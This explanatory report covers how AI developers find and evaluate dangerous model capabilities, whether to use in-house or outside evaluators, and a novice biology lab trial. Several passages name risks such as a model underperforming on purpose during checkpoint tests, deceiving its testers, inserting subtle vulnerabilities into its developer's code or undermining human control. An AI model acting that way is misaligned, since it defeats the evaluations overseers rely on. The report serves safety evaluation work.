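# In-house and outside expertise in finding and evaluating AI risks, from planning to use

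## Who tests an AI model, and at which stages

Companies that train advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. They look mainly for risks of large-scale harm: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and behaviour that escapes the control of the people running the model. A model's developer, the company that trains it and decides on its release, does much of this testing with its own staff. It also hires outsiders or gives them access to the model. They may check the developer's results, test by other methods, or add skills and capacity it lacks.

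An AI model acquires its abilities during training, from very large amounts of data, and may end up with dangerous ones that its developer neither sought nor expected. Abilities can also go unnoticed for a while. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) noted in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it performed when prompted to reason step by step. Developers therefore have to look for a model's dangers, because they cannot infer them from its design.

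### Finding a risk and measuring it

Risk identification means working out which harms a model could cause, and how. Risk evaluation means testing or judging how feasible a particular model makes one of those harms.

Biologists and security specialists begin the work of identifying how a model could help someone make a pathogen, and they can start before the model exists. They work out who might try, what steps that person would have to take and in what order, and where most attempts would fail. The result is a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where a model would help. For example, the experts might conclude that a novice could find the instructions but would fail at the laboratory work. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the large developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls such a step a "bottleneck".

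Evaluators test whether a particular model removes the bottleneck. The easiest method is to compare it with an older model that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it probably adds no new danger. A more direct test measures laboratory skill. If novices using the model still perform well below a trained virologist on the key tasks, the testers have some evidence that the bottleneck remains. The most realistic and most expensive test is a controlled trial in which novices work through a safe simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of the model's contribution.

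Risk identification and evaluation can fail separately. If experts pick the wrong bottleneck, even a flawless test will measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model that can't devise new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. A sound threat model is also of little use if the testers are poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with better tools next year.

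International standards for risk management class testing as "risk analysis" and use "risk evaluation" for the later judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms the same way. AI developers, however, mostly call the tests themselves "evaluations".

### From planning to use

Work on risks starts at the planning stage. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind uses its own specialists, its lists of known risks and outside research to decide which risks could be severe. It has identified four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and a combined area covering models that speed up AI research and models that undermine human control. For each area, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. Planning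 also involves estimating how capable the next model will be. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to forecast from tests of earlier and smaller models, but warned that some abilities emerge only at greater scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers exempt training runs below a certain amount of computing from full assessment, unless the model is a specialist one trained mainly on data such as biological sequences.

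A model first learns from a very large body of data (pre-training), and then the developer adds skills and shapes its behaviour (post-training). Staff save versions of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can run quick automatic tests on them. They may track how well the model predicts scientific text or how it scores on standard question sets, and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. A sudden jump leads to closer testing, and perhaps to tighter security for the rest of the run. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention because it can mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose. These early results are rough because a question set may reveal little about a model before post-training.

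The heavier tests come late in development. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it compares checkpoints with the last version it fully assessed. It repeats the full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The choice of checkpoint affects what testers learn, because a model that has already learned to refuse dangerous requests may score low simply by declining to answer. Testers also have little time. The Frontier Model Forum says automatic comparisons take days, while bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, or longer if they find something worrying.

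Most developers keep their testers apart from the teams that build the model, and some also separate them from the people who decide, after testing, whether to release it, so that project deadlines have less influence on the findings. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. Outside evaluators can supply evidence and criticism but have no veto.

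Release is often gradual. A developer may first give the model to a few trusted partners and to red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model or its protections fail, then widen access as evidence accumulates. Testing continues after release because, as Shevlane and colleagues noted, users find applications and tricks that no tester foresaw, and the developer changes the model, for example by connecting it to new tools. At this stage the evidence shifts from tests to records of use and incident reports, which outsiders rarely see in full. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers disclose only limited data on how people use their models, and that researchers often have to infer this from surveys and voluntary reports.

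Internal use does not fit neatly into the sequence of stages, because developers use their own models, often unreleased ones, for programming and research both before and after release. Some risks still arise mainly after release. A novice with no connection to the company, for example, can misuse a model only once it is widely available. But a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do harm inside the company before release, and a thief could steal it before any customer has seen it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that even internal deployment might call for testing beforehand, and gave the example of a coding assistant able to insert subtle vulnerabilities into the developer's own software.

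Company rules now partly cover internal use. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release, but it reviews high-risk internal deployments where the danger comes from AI research or from loss of control. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds than any model it has already analysed in public. Because the deadline runs from that determination, staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears. The issue became pressing at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that the unreleased model Astra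 might reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability.

### The two-step assessment

Most large developers have documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out how test results should affect their decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares twelve developers' frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add protections. The usual assessment has two steps: determining whether the model crosses a threshold and, if it does, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

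Anthropic, for instance, sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. To test for such a threshold, testers use the model as a well-equipped user might, with software tools and generous computing time. Google DeepMind also sets a lower "alert threshold" to leave a margin for progress between full assessments. If the model crosses no threshold, the company considers the risk acceptable and does not go on to the second step.

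A weak test at the first step can therefore let a dangerous model through unexamined. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk that it had greatly underestimated the models' capabilities to be low. In February 2026 it added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that trying to do so relied on more subjective judgement than it liked.

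The second step is to assess the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Safeguards include trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Testers try to get round them, and the developer then weighs the results against other considerations. Google DeepMind lists the scale of the release, the record of past misuse, and whether a rival's public model already offers the same ability with weaker protection. For its main thresholds, it adds a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The comparison with rivals is open to objection because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the total risk can rise unnoticed if every developer measures itself against the others.

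Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI keeps a threat model for each area of severe risk and sets measurable thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI can also act before a model reaches a threshold. In June 2025, as its models neared the High level in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, tighter security and work with external experts.

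According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy matched each capability level with required protections and a promise to pause if the company could not provide them in time. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened that link with a rewrite that kept thresholds but put more weight on risk reports, which are written arguments about how much risk its models pose. It promises to publish these reports every three to six months. The policy therefore depends more on the quality of the arguments, and so on the people able to check them.

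### The people who do the testing

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described three sources of evidence about a model. The first was internal evaluation by the developer. They saw no substitute for this, because the developer's researchers know the model's design and can examine it more deeply than an outsider who only sends it questions. The second was external research access, which lets outside researchers explore a model or test particular properties. The third was external audit, in which an independent body evaluates the model to help judge whether it is safe to release. In an early case of outside testing, ARC Evals, a non-profit team since renamed METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help. But Shevlane and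 colleagues described the supply of auditors as under-developed.

Ziosi and colleagues report that external evaluation has become increasingly common. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessors under specified conditions, and Anthropic has added outside review of its risk reports in certain cases. In embedded assessment, a newer arrangement, outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents.

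The in-house evaluation team still has the central role. It builds tests, runs them on successive checkpoints and writes up the results. The developer also consults subject experts, such as virologists or specialists in computer intrusion, on threat models, or contracts them to probe a model and interpret its answers. Vendors are firms that sell testing work. Independent evaluators are outside bodies, often non-profits, that choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also test models. Unaffiliated researchers, many of them at universities, work with whatever access the public has or the developer grants. Their position is the least secure because they might face a lawsuit or lose their accounts, and some scholars have proposed legal protection for those who test in good faith.

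A vendor and an independent evaluator may run the same test on the same model, but they differ in who controls the work. The developer tells a vendor what to test, receives the findings and decides what to do with them. An independent evaluator chooses its own questions and methods and is responsible for its conclusions, even if it depends on the developer for access.

Many arrangements fall between the two. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. To guard against such dependence, Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and advises against using teams that depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. By that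 standard, an evaluator with full freedom over its methods could still lack sufficient independence from the developer.

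## Reasons to go outside and reasons to stay in-house

A developer that tests its models has to assign many separate jobs, such as writing a threat model, building a test, running it on each checkpoint, judging the results, and attacking the safeguards. It can give each job to its own staff, a vendor, a hired expert, or an independent evaluator. It can also split a job. For example, biosecurity specialists might design a laboratory test that the developer's engineers then run on every new version.

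Outside evaluation is not always necessary. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed bodies that would verify AI systems. They first ask whether a system needs evaluation in its particular use and whether an independent body has to do it. They accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. In their example, a model that screens job applicants may warrant an independent evaluation, while the same model drafting emails does not.

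### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from August of that year, distinguishes three uses of outsiders: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Outsiders can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring. Since this takes time and computing, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They can also review the method, asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles, for example. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reviewing the method early, while the developer can still change the test. Outsiders can also examine the whole argument from the test results to the decision on release. Each of these checks can miss problems.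 A rerun may expose a scoring error, but it will repeat the misleading result of a badly designed test. A method review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. A review of the argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

Robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods. Evaluators may bring their own tasks and scoring, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum suggests adding these tests to confirmation when a model is near or past a capability threshold. For a model far below every threshold, it thinks targeted confirmation may be enough. It also wants evaluators to test a version close to the one the public will use, so they don't spend time on quirks of an unfinished model.

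Supplementation means using outsiders to add skill or capacity to the developer's own work, rather than to check a claim. They design a test in a field the company knows poorly, or help during a period of intensive testing. The Forum recommends supplementation where the developer lacks expertise or staff, and says it works only if the outsiders have a clear task and understand the system.

For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI had to choose between having outsiders review its tests and having them run their own. It wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company ran this training itself and then asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several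 weeks. It changed the final training process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skill to run such experiments. This avoided much duplicated work, but the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's own attempts to make the model dangerous.

The Forum is the developers' trade body. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and *Our mission* describes it as an industry-supported non-profit that does not lobby. Its recommendations describe what members do or are considering and set no standard. Under them, the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them.

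In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from the needs of users, insurers and governments, who have to rely on safety claims they can't check. They want auditors to see confidential information and define their own criteria. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, so they too have an interest in the answer. The disagreement is largely about who the evidence has to satisfy. A developer that only needs help with its own decision can reasonably decide how much help to get, but its control over the testing weakens the evidence if people outside the company need to rely on the result.

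### What outsiders can add

Expertise is the most straightforward reason to go outside. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, OpenAI said that no single organisation could easily hire world-class experts in every relevant subject. It described a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information for creating biological threats. Outside biosecurity experts helped design the tasks, gave the participants safety training and graded the results. The study also drew on in-house knowledge of AI, because participants had to learn how to get the best out of the model.

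A developer may need a particular specialist for only a few weeks a year. The Frontier Model Forum points out that hiring outsiders lets a developer avoid keeping a large permanent team for every possible danger. Some outsiders also bring unusual combinations of skills. For example, OpenAI worked with a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that knew both conventional cybersecurity and the security of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several developers can recognise problems they have seen elsewhere and spread good practice.

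Outsiders can also add capacity during the bursts of heavy testing before releases. An in-house team large enough for the busiest month may have too little to do in the others. AI agents can do some of the routine work, which may reduce the number of people needed at a peak.

A developer with enough skilled staff may still go outside for different methods. The Frontier Model Forum cites as examples METR, which has built its own tasks to measure whether a model can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its users. If two teams reach similar conclusions using different methods, those conclusions are less likely to come from a flaw in one test. A large company can get part of this benefit internally. The Forum counts tests by in-house specialists as robustness work if the specialists are sufficiently independent of the main testing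 team.

Independence matters for accuracy and trust. On accuracy, Brundage and colleagues warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. They also describe pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet its release date. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite testing by the British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. These cases don't show how many of the problems the developers would have found themselves with the same extra time and effort.

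*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares self-evaluation to a company auditing its own accounts. It argues that even a careful and open self-evaluation cannot be credible, because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same. The comparison is persuasive about trust but less so about accuracy, since a company can be right about its own model and still fail to convince anyone. The paper also argues that regulators rarely know enough about the subject to design good tests themselves, and proposes to fill this gap with its own method, which combines outside professionals with automated judging. Outside evaluators can be more or less independent, and are less so if the developer chooses and pays them.

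Access to classified knowledge is a narrower reason to go outside. Government institutes can build tests around what a government knows about weapons programmes, which a developer's staff usually can't see. But in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues caution against overestimating how often testers need a security clearance. They say much of the work on biological risk can measure abilities that aren't secret, such as how well a model explains a laboratory method or helps someone work out why an experiment failed.

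### What a developer loses by going outside

The main drawback of using outsiders is that they lack context. People who work with a model every day know how it behaves, which faults the company has already fixed and which results look odd. A practitioner's guide, hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, argues against outsourcing the study of an AI product's failures. It says that outsiders tend to label failures superficially, because an expert's knowledge of the product and its users doesn't fit into written instructions, and that the people who see the failures lose contact with the people who could fix them.

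The guide makes an exception for mechanical tasks, such as checking whether a text contains a phone number. It also supports bringing outside experts into the internal process, as the flashcard company AnkiHub did when it hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical content. The advice concerns ordinary products, whose makers mainly want to improve them. A company that tests for dangerous abilities may also have to convince outsiders with the results, which is harder if the whole team is internal.

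Outside evaluators lack context partly because developers limit their access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have given evaluators no access to the developer's live internal systems. Without it, outsiders struggle to judge whether the company's internal safeguards are good enough. Better access would reduce this disadvantage, though it wouldn't give an outsider the experience of someone who had worked on the model for a year.

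Giving outside assessors more access, however, makes it harder to keep information secret. A developer may have to reveal unreleased abilities, details of training, or a version of the model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI requires its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews what they want to publish. Some tests also depend on secret material, so repeating an experiment exactly may require software that the company won't share.

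The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported the view of some industry groups that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. This is a reason to keep some internal findings confidential, but a weaker reason to exclude outside evaluators who have agreed to confidentiality. The agency found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time, but thought internal evaluations were unlikely to be enough on their own because companies might judge themselves too leniently.

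Using an outside evaluator also costs money beyond the fee. Someone has to arrange secure access, explain the system and read the results, and any test that is repeated uses computing time twice. A study that needs tight security and many hours from a large number of participants is expensive whoever runs it. OpenAI gave those needs as the main reasons its biology study was expensive.

Delay is harder to assess because developers often avoid it by giving outsiders very little time. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and often only days. They also generally have a fraction of a developer's computing power, staff and specialised tools. Technical problems take up part of the time, limits on the number of questions can slow an evaluation severely, and a change to the model partway through can make earlier results useless. A short test avoids delaying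 the release, but if it finds no problems in a few days, that is only weak evidence that the model has none.

Even a developer willing to wait may struggle to find a qualified evaluator. Ziosi and colleagues say that a handful of well-resourced organisations hold most of the capacity for rigorous outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes together had perhaps a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, while METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Small evaluators may also turn down the riskiest models if they fear being sued for far more than their fees. A developer that relies on outsiders for an essential test could therefore find nobody to run it shortly before a release.

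### When hiring costs less than employing

The case for hiring depends on how the workload varies over the year. In an invented example, a developer employs 10 specialists and has three releases a year, each preceded by six weeks of heavy testing. It needs 40 specialists during those 18 weeks and 10 during the other 34.

An organization that needs 30 more people for 18 busy weeks a year could employ them all year and pay for 30 × 52 = 1,560 person-weeks. Or it could hire 30 outsiders for the busy weeks only and pay for 30 × 18 = 540 person-weeks. Since 1,560 divided by 540 is about 2.9, outsiders are cheaper as long as their weekly rate is less than about 2.9 times the weekly cost of staff.

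Outsiders also have to learn the model, the tools and the security rules. If each spends two weeks on this before every release, the developer pays for another 30 × 2 × 3 = 180 person-weeks. The total rises to 720, and the limit falls to about 2.2 times the staff rate.

The limit falls again if the extra employees have useful work in quiet periods. They would have 1,020 person-weeks between peaks. If they spent half that time on work the developer would otherwise have paid for, such as building tests for the next model, the limit would drop from 2.2 to about 1.5.

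More frequent releases reduce the advantage of hiring outside experts because in-house staff have fewer quiet periods. The table uses six weeks of testing and two weeks of learning for every release, and leaves out useful work done between peaks.

| Releases a year | Busy weeks | Highest rate at which hiring wins, without learning time | Highest rate with learning time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 18 | 2.9 times staff rate | 2.2 times staff rate |
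| 4 | 24 | 2.2 times staff rate | 1.6 times staff rate |
| 6 | 36 | 1.4 times staff rate | 1.1 times staff rate |

At six releases a year, the workload is almost steady, and permanent staff are cheaper unless outsiders cost barely more than employees. A developer could cut the learning time by bringing back the same outsiders for every release, but people who work on its models for most of the year are almost permanent staff already. The calculation also assumes that the developer can recruit 30 suitable employees. If the best specialists want to stay at a university or a government laboratory, the developer may only be able to hire them for short periods.

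### When a second team finds more flaws

Another invented example concerns detection. Suppose the in-house team has a probability *a* of missing a serious flaw and an outside team has a probability *b* of missing it. The correlation *r* measures how far they tend to miss the same flaws. It is zero if one team's failure tells us nothing about the other's. The chance that both miss the flaw is:

*ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))*

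The first part, *ab*, is the chance that both miss it when their failures are unrelated. The second part, the covariance, adds the effect of shared blind spots.

Suppose the in-house team misses 20% of flaws (*a* = 0.2) and the outsiders miss 40% (*b* = 0.4). If their failures are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of flaws get past both, so out of 100 flaws, the outsiders catch 12 of the 20 that the in-house team missed. If *r* = 0.5, the share that gets past both rises to 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.196, or about 18%, and the outsiders catch only about 2 of the 20. When *r* reaches about 0.61, they catch none of them.

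Greater skill may not make up for shared blind spots. Suppose the developer replaces these outsiders with a team as good as its own, which misses 20% of flaws, but the correlation between the two teams' failures remains 0.5. Then 12% of flaws get past both teams, compared with 8% when the outside team was weaker but its failures were unrelated to those of the in-house team.

Outsiders who repeat the in-house methods will find few of the flaws those methods miss. If both teams use the same threat model and prompts, they will probably overlook the same routes to harm. Repeating the work can still catch scoring mistakes, since a second team is unlikely to make the same one by chance, and it gives other people more reason to believe the reported numbers.

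How much the developer tells the outsiders also affects the overlap. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving people who attack the safeguards a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't waste time finding them again. This can reduce the overlap if they use the list to look elsewhere. Sharing the in-house team's prompts and assumptions may increase it. A developer doesn't know *r* for flaws that nobody has found, but could roughly estimate it by planting known flaws in a test system and recording which team finds which.

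### Four ways to develop an evaluation

Thurnherr and colleagues consider who should build a test. Their memo is for governments, particularly their AI safety institutes, and compares four approaches. The table shows each approach beside its nearest equivalent for a developer.

| Approach in the memo | Main advantages | Main drawbacks | Nearest equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute builds the test | Security, independence, access to classified information | High cost; does little to develop outside evaluators | In-house work, without the independence or classified access |
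| An institute builds it with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified information | High cost; time spent on coordination | Staff working with hired experts or a vendor |
| An institute or company funds others to build it | Flexibility, replication, more evaluators | Less control over quality; less public accountability | A grant or contract that leaves the method to an independent evaluator |
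| An AI company builds it | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less outside oversight | In-house work |

Keeping the work in-house makes a government institute more independent of the companies, but makes a developer's evaluations less independent. Other considerations apply to both: they have closer control over work they do themselves, and working with outside experts takes effort to coordinate. A developer doesn't share an institute's duty to build up a market of evaluators, although it would benefit from having more of them to choose from.

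The memo's selection process is more useful to a developer than the four categories. The developer first identifies who is capable of the work, considering expertise, clearance, access to the model and money. It then compares those candidates on how quickly they could do the work, whether they are independent enough for the seriousness of the risk, and whether anyone could tell if their test didn't work. In-house development is easier to defend if outsiders can check the test, and a conflict of interest matters more if they can't.

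The memo works through three cases. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access to the model, so the memo assigns it to government institutes. A trial of whether novices gain from publicly available biological information needs subject experts but probably no secret information, so the memo recommends funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring companies to build tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for cyberattack tests that use only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. A developer would need government help in the first case. In the other two, it could combine its own staff with outside specialists and still ask an independent group to test by another method.

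Developing a test and running it are different jobs, but according to the memo they should not be completely separated, because evaluators may need to know how a test was built to interpret its results. A developer that buys a test from a vendor should therefore ask for an explanation of the design as well as the questions and the scoring software.

### Questions for each piece of work

A developer can ask these questions in order about any piece of risk work:

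1. **Is the work necessary for this model and this use?** A model close to a capability threshold needs more scrutiny than one far below it.
2. **Do the developer's staff have the knowledge and any clearance required?** If they don't, the developer needs outside experts or a government institute from the design stage.
3. **Does the work depend on context or access that outsiders can't have in time?** If it does, staff should run it, and outsiders can review the method and results.
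4. **Who has to trust the result, and could anyone outside check it?** If outsiders must rely on a finding that they can't check themselves, an independent evaluator should do the work or confirm it with adequate access.
5. **Is the aim to repeat a result or to find what the in-house team missed?** Repetition calls for the same method, while a search for missed flaws calls for people with different methods and assumptions.
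6. **Is the need for extra people temporary?** The developer should compare the outsiders' full cost, including learning time, with the cost of staff who would also be available between releases.
7. **Is a qualified evaluator available for long enough to do useful work?** If not, the developer can narrow the task, move the release date or do the work itself and state plainly that nobody independent has checked it.

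## Identifying risks with subject experts

Subject experts can begin a threat model before there is an AI model to test, but they need the developer's help to turn it into a useful test. A virologist knows where laboratory work tends to go wrong, while the developer's staff know what the next model will probably be able to do. The work has five stages: choosing a harm, listing the steps a person would need to take to cause it, finding the steps that stop most people, turning those into test tasks, and setting the score that would cause concern.

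### From a harm to a test

To choose a harm, the experts explain what attackers have tried before and what is technically plausible. The developer's staff forecast the model's abilities and describe the tools it will have and who will be able to use it. The choice of experts affects the choice of harm, because virus experts will mostly describe harms involving viruses. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that advises on responsible AI development, suggests in a working draft that teams first settle what kind of expertise they need, and warns that the scope of the question affects who seems relevant. Many developers appear to do this step poorly, as Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

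The experts then write out the steps a particular kind of attacker would take to cause the harm, since a novice working alone faces different obstacles from a trained team. For a biological weapon, the steps might be finding instructions, getting materials, doing the laboratory work, producing the weapon and releasing it. Staff mark the steps where the attacker might use a model, for example to plan an experiment or to work out from a photograph why it failed. The document could help an attacker, so staff also have to limit who can read it.

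The next job is to find the bottlenecks. In an invented example, a route has four steps. Of the people who reach each step, 90% complete the first, 80% the second, 50% the third and 10% the fourth, so the overall success rate is 3.6%. A model that raised the first figure to 100% would raise the overall rate only to 4%, but one that raised the last figure to 40% would raise it to 14.4%. The experts estimate such figures from their experience of training students and watching experiments fail. Staff add what they know about where earlier models helped and where they gave wrong answers.

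The experts design harmless test tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous step, and they write the marking scheme. Staff supply the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse, along with the software, computing time and a comparison group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study of this kind. The study tested whether an unreleased version of Reflection's model Beam would help a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, another company's model, would. Two outside influenza specialists worked with in-house experts at the firm Nemesys Insights to decide what to look for in the plans, how to mark them and how to weight each part. The participants did no laboratory work, so the study gives little evidence about whether anyone could carry out the plans. Reflection also acknowledges that the results are not statistically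 significant.

Experts can help set the score of concern by explaining what a score means in practice, such as whether it matches that of a first-year student or an experienced technician. The developer has to decide how much danger it will accept and what it will do if the model reaches that score. It is safer to decide this before the test, because people can easily find reasons to dismiss an inconvenient result.

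### A laboratory trial with novices

Experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, and one way to check is to have people attempt the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the largest public trial of this kind. "LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI model behind most chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. A group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous exchanges switched off.

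The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

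The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
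|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few people finished, and it includes both a modest reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.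 Given the success rates they saw, they calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The trial also showed that some assumptions about bottlenecks were wrong. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a step expected to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. A developer that had built its tests around cell growth would have focused on a step that many novices could already complete without AI.

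In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the DNA task with colleagues from the research organisation RAND and from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that has also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) in the original analysis.

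The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that people could solve entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models, although better advice doesn't guarantee success in the lab. Nobody can know how many of the people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as those with only the internet. If much of a bottleneck is computational, the gap between lab studies and computer-based studies could narrow quickly.

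### Who ran the trial and who paid

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial with a researcher from METR. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. Hong and colleagues do not say who commissioned it. They consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over the design. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Staff from six large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped with design and operations, and the developers also contributed money through the Frontier Model Forum, their trade body.

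A single developer would have struggled to run the same trial in time for a release. METR (2026) put the cost at $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant. A large developer could afford that, but finding the time would have been harder. Four people worked on little else for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. Release schedules rarely leave that much time, and companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. A single developer would also have needed its rivals' help to include their models without filters. For comparison, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants.

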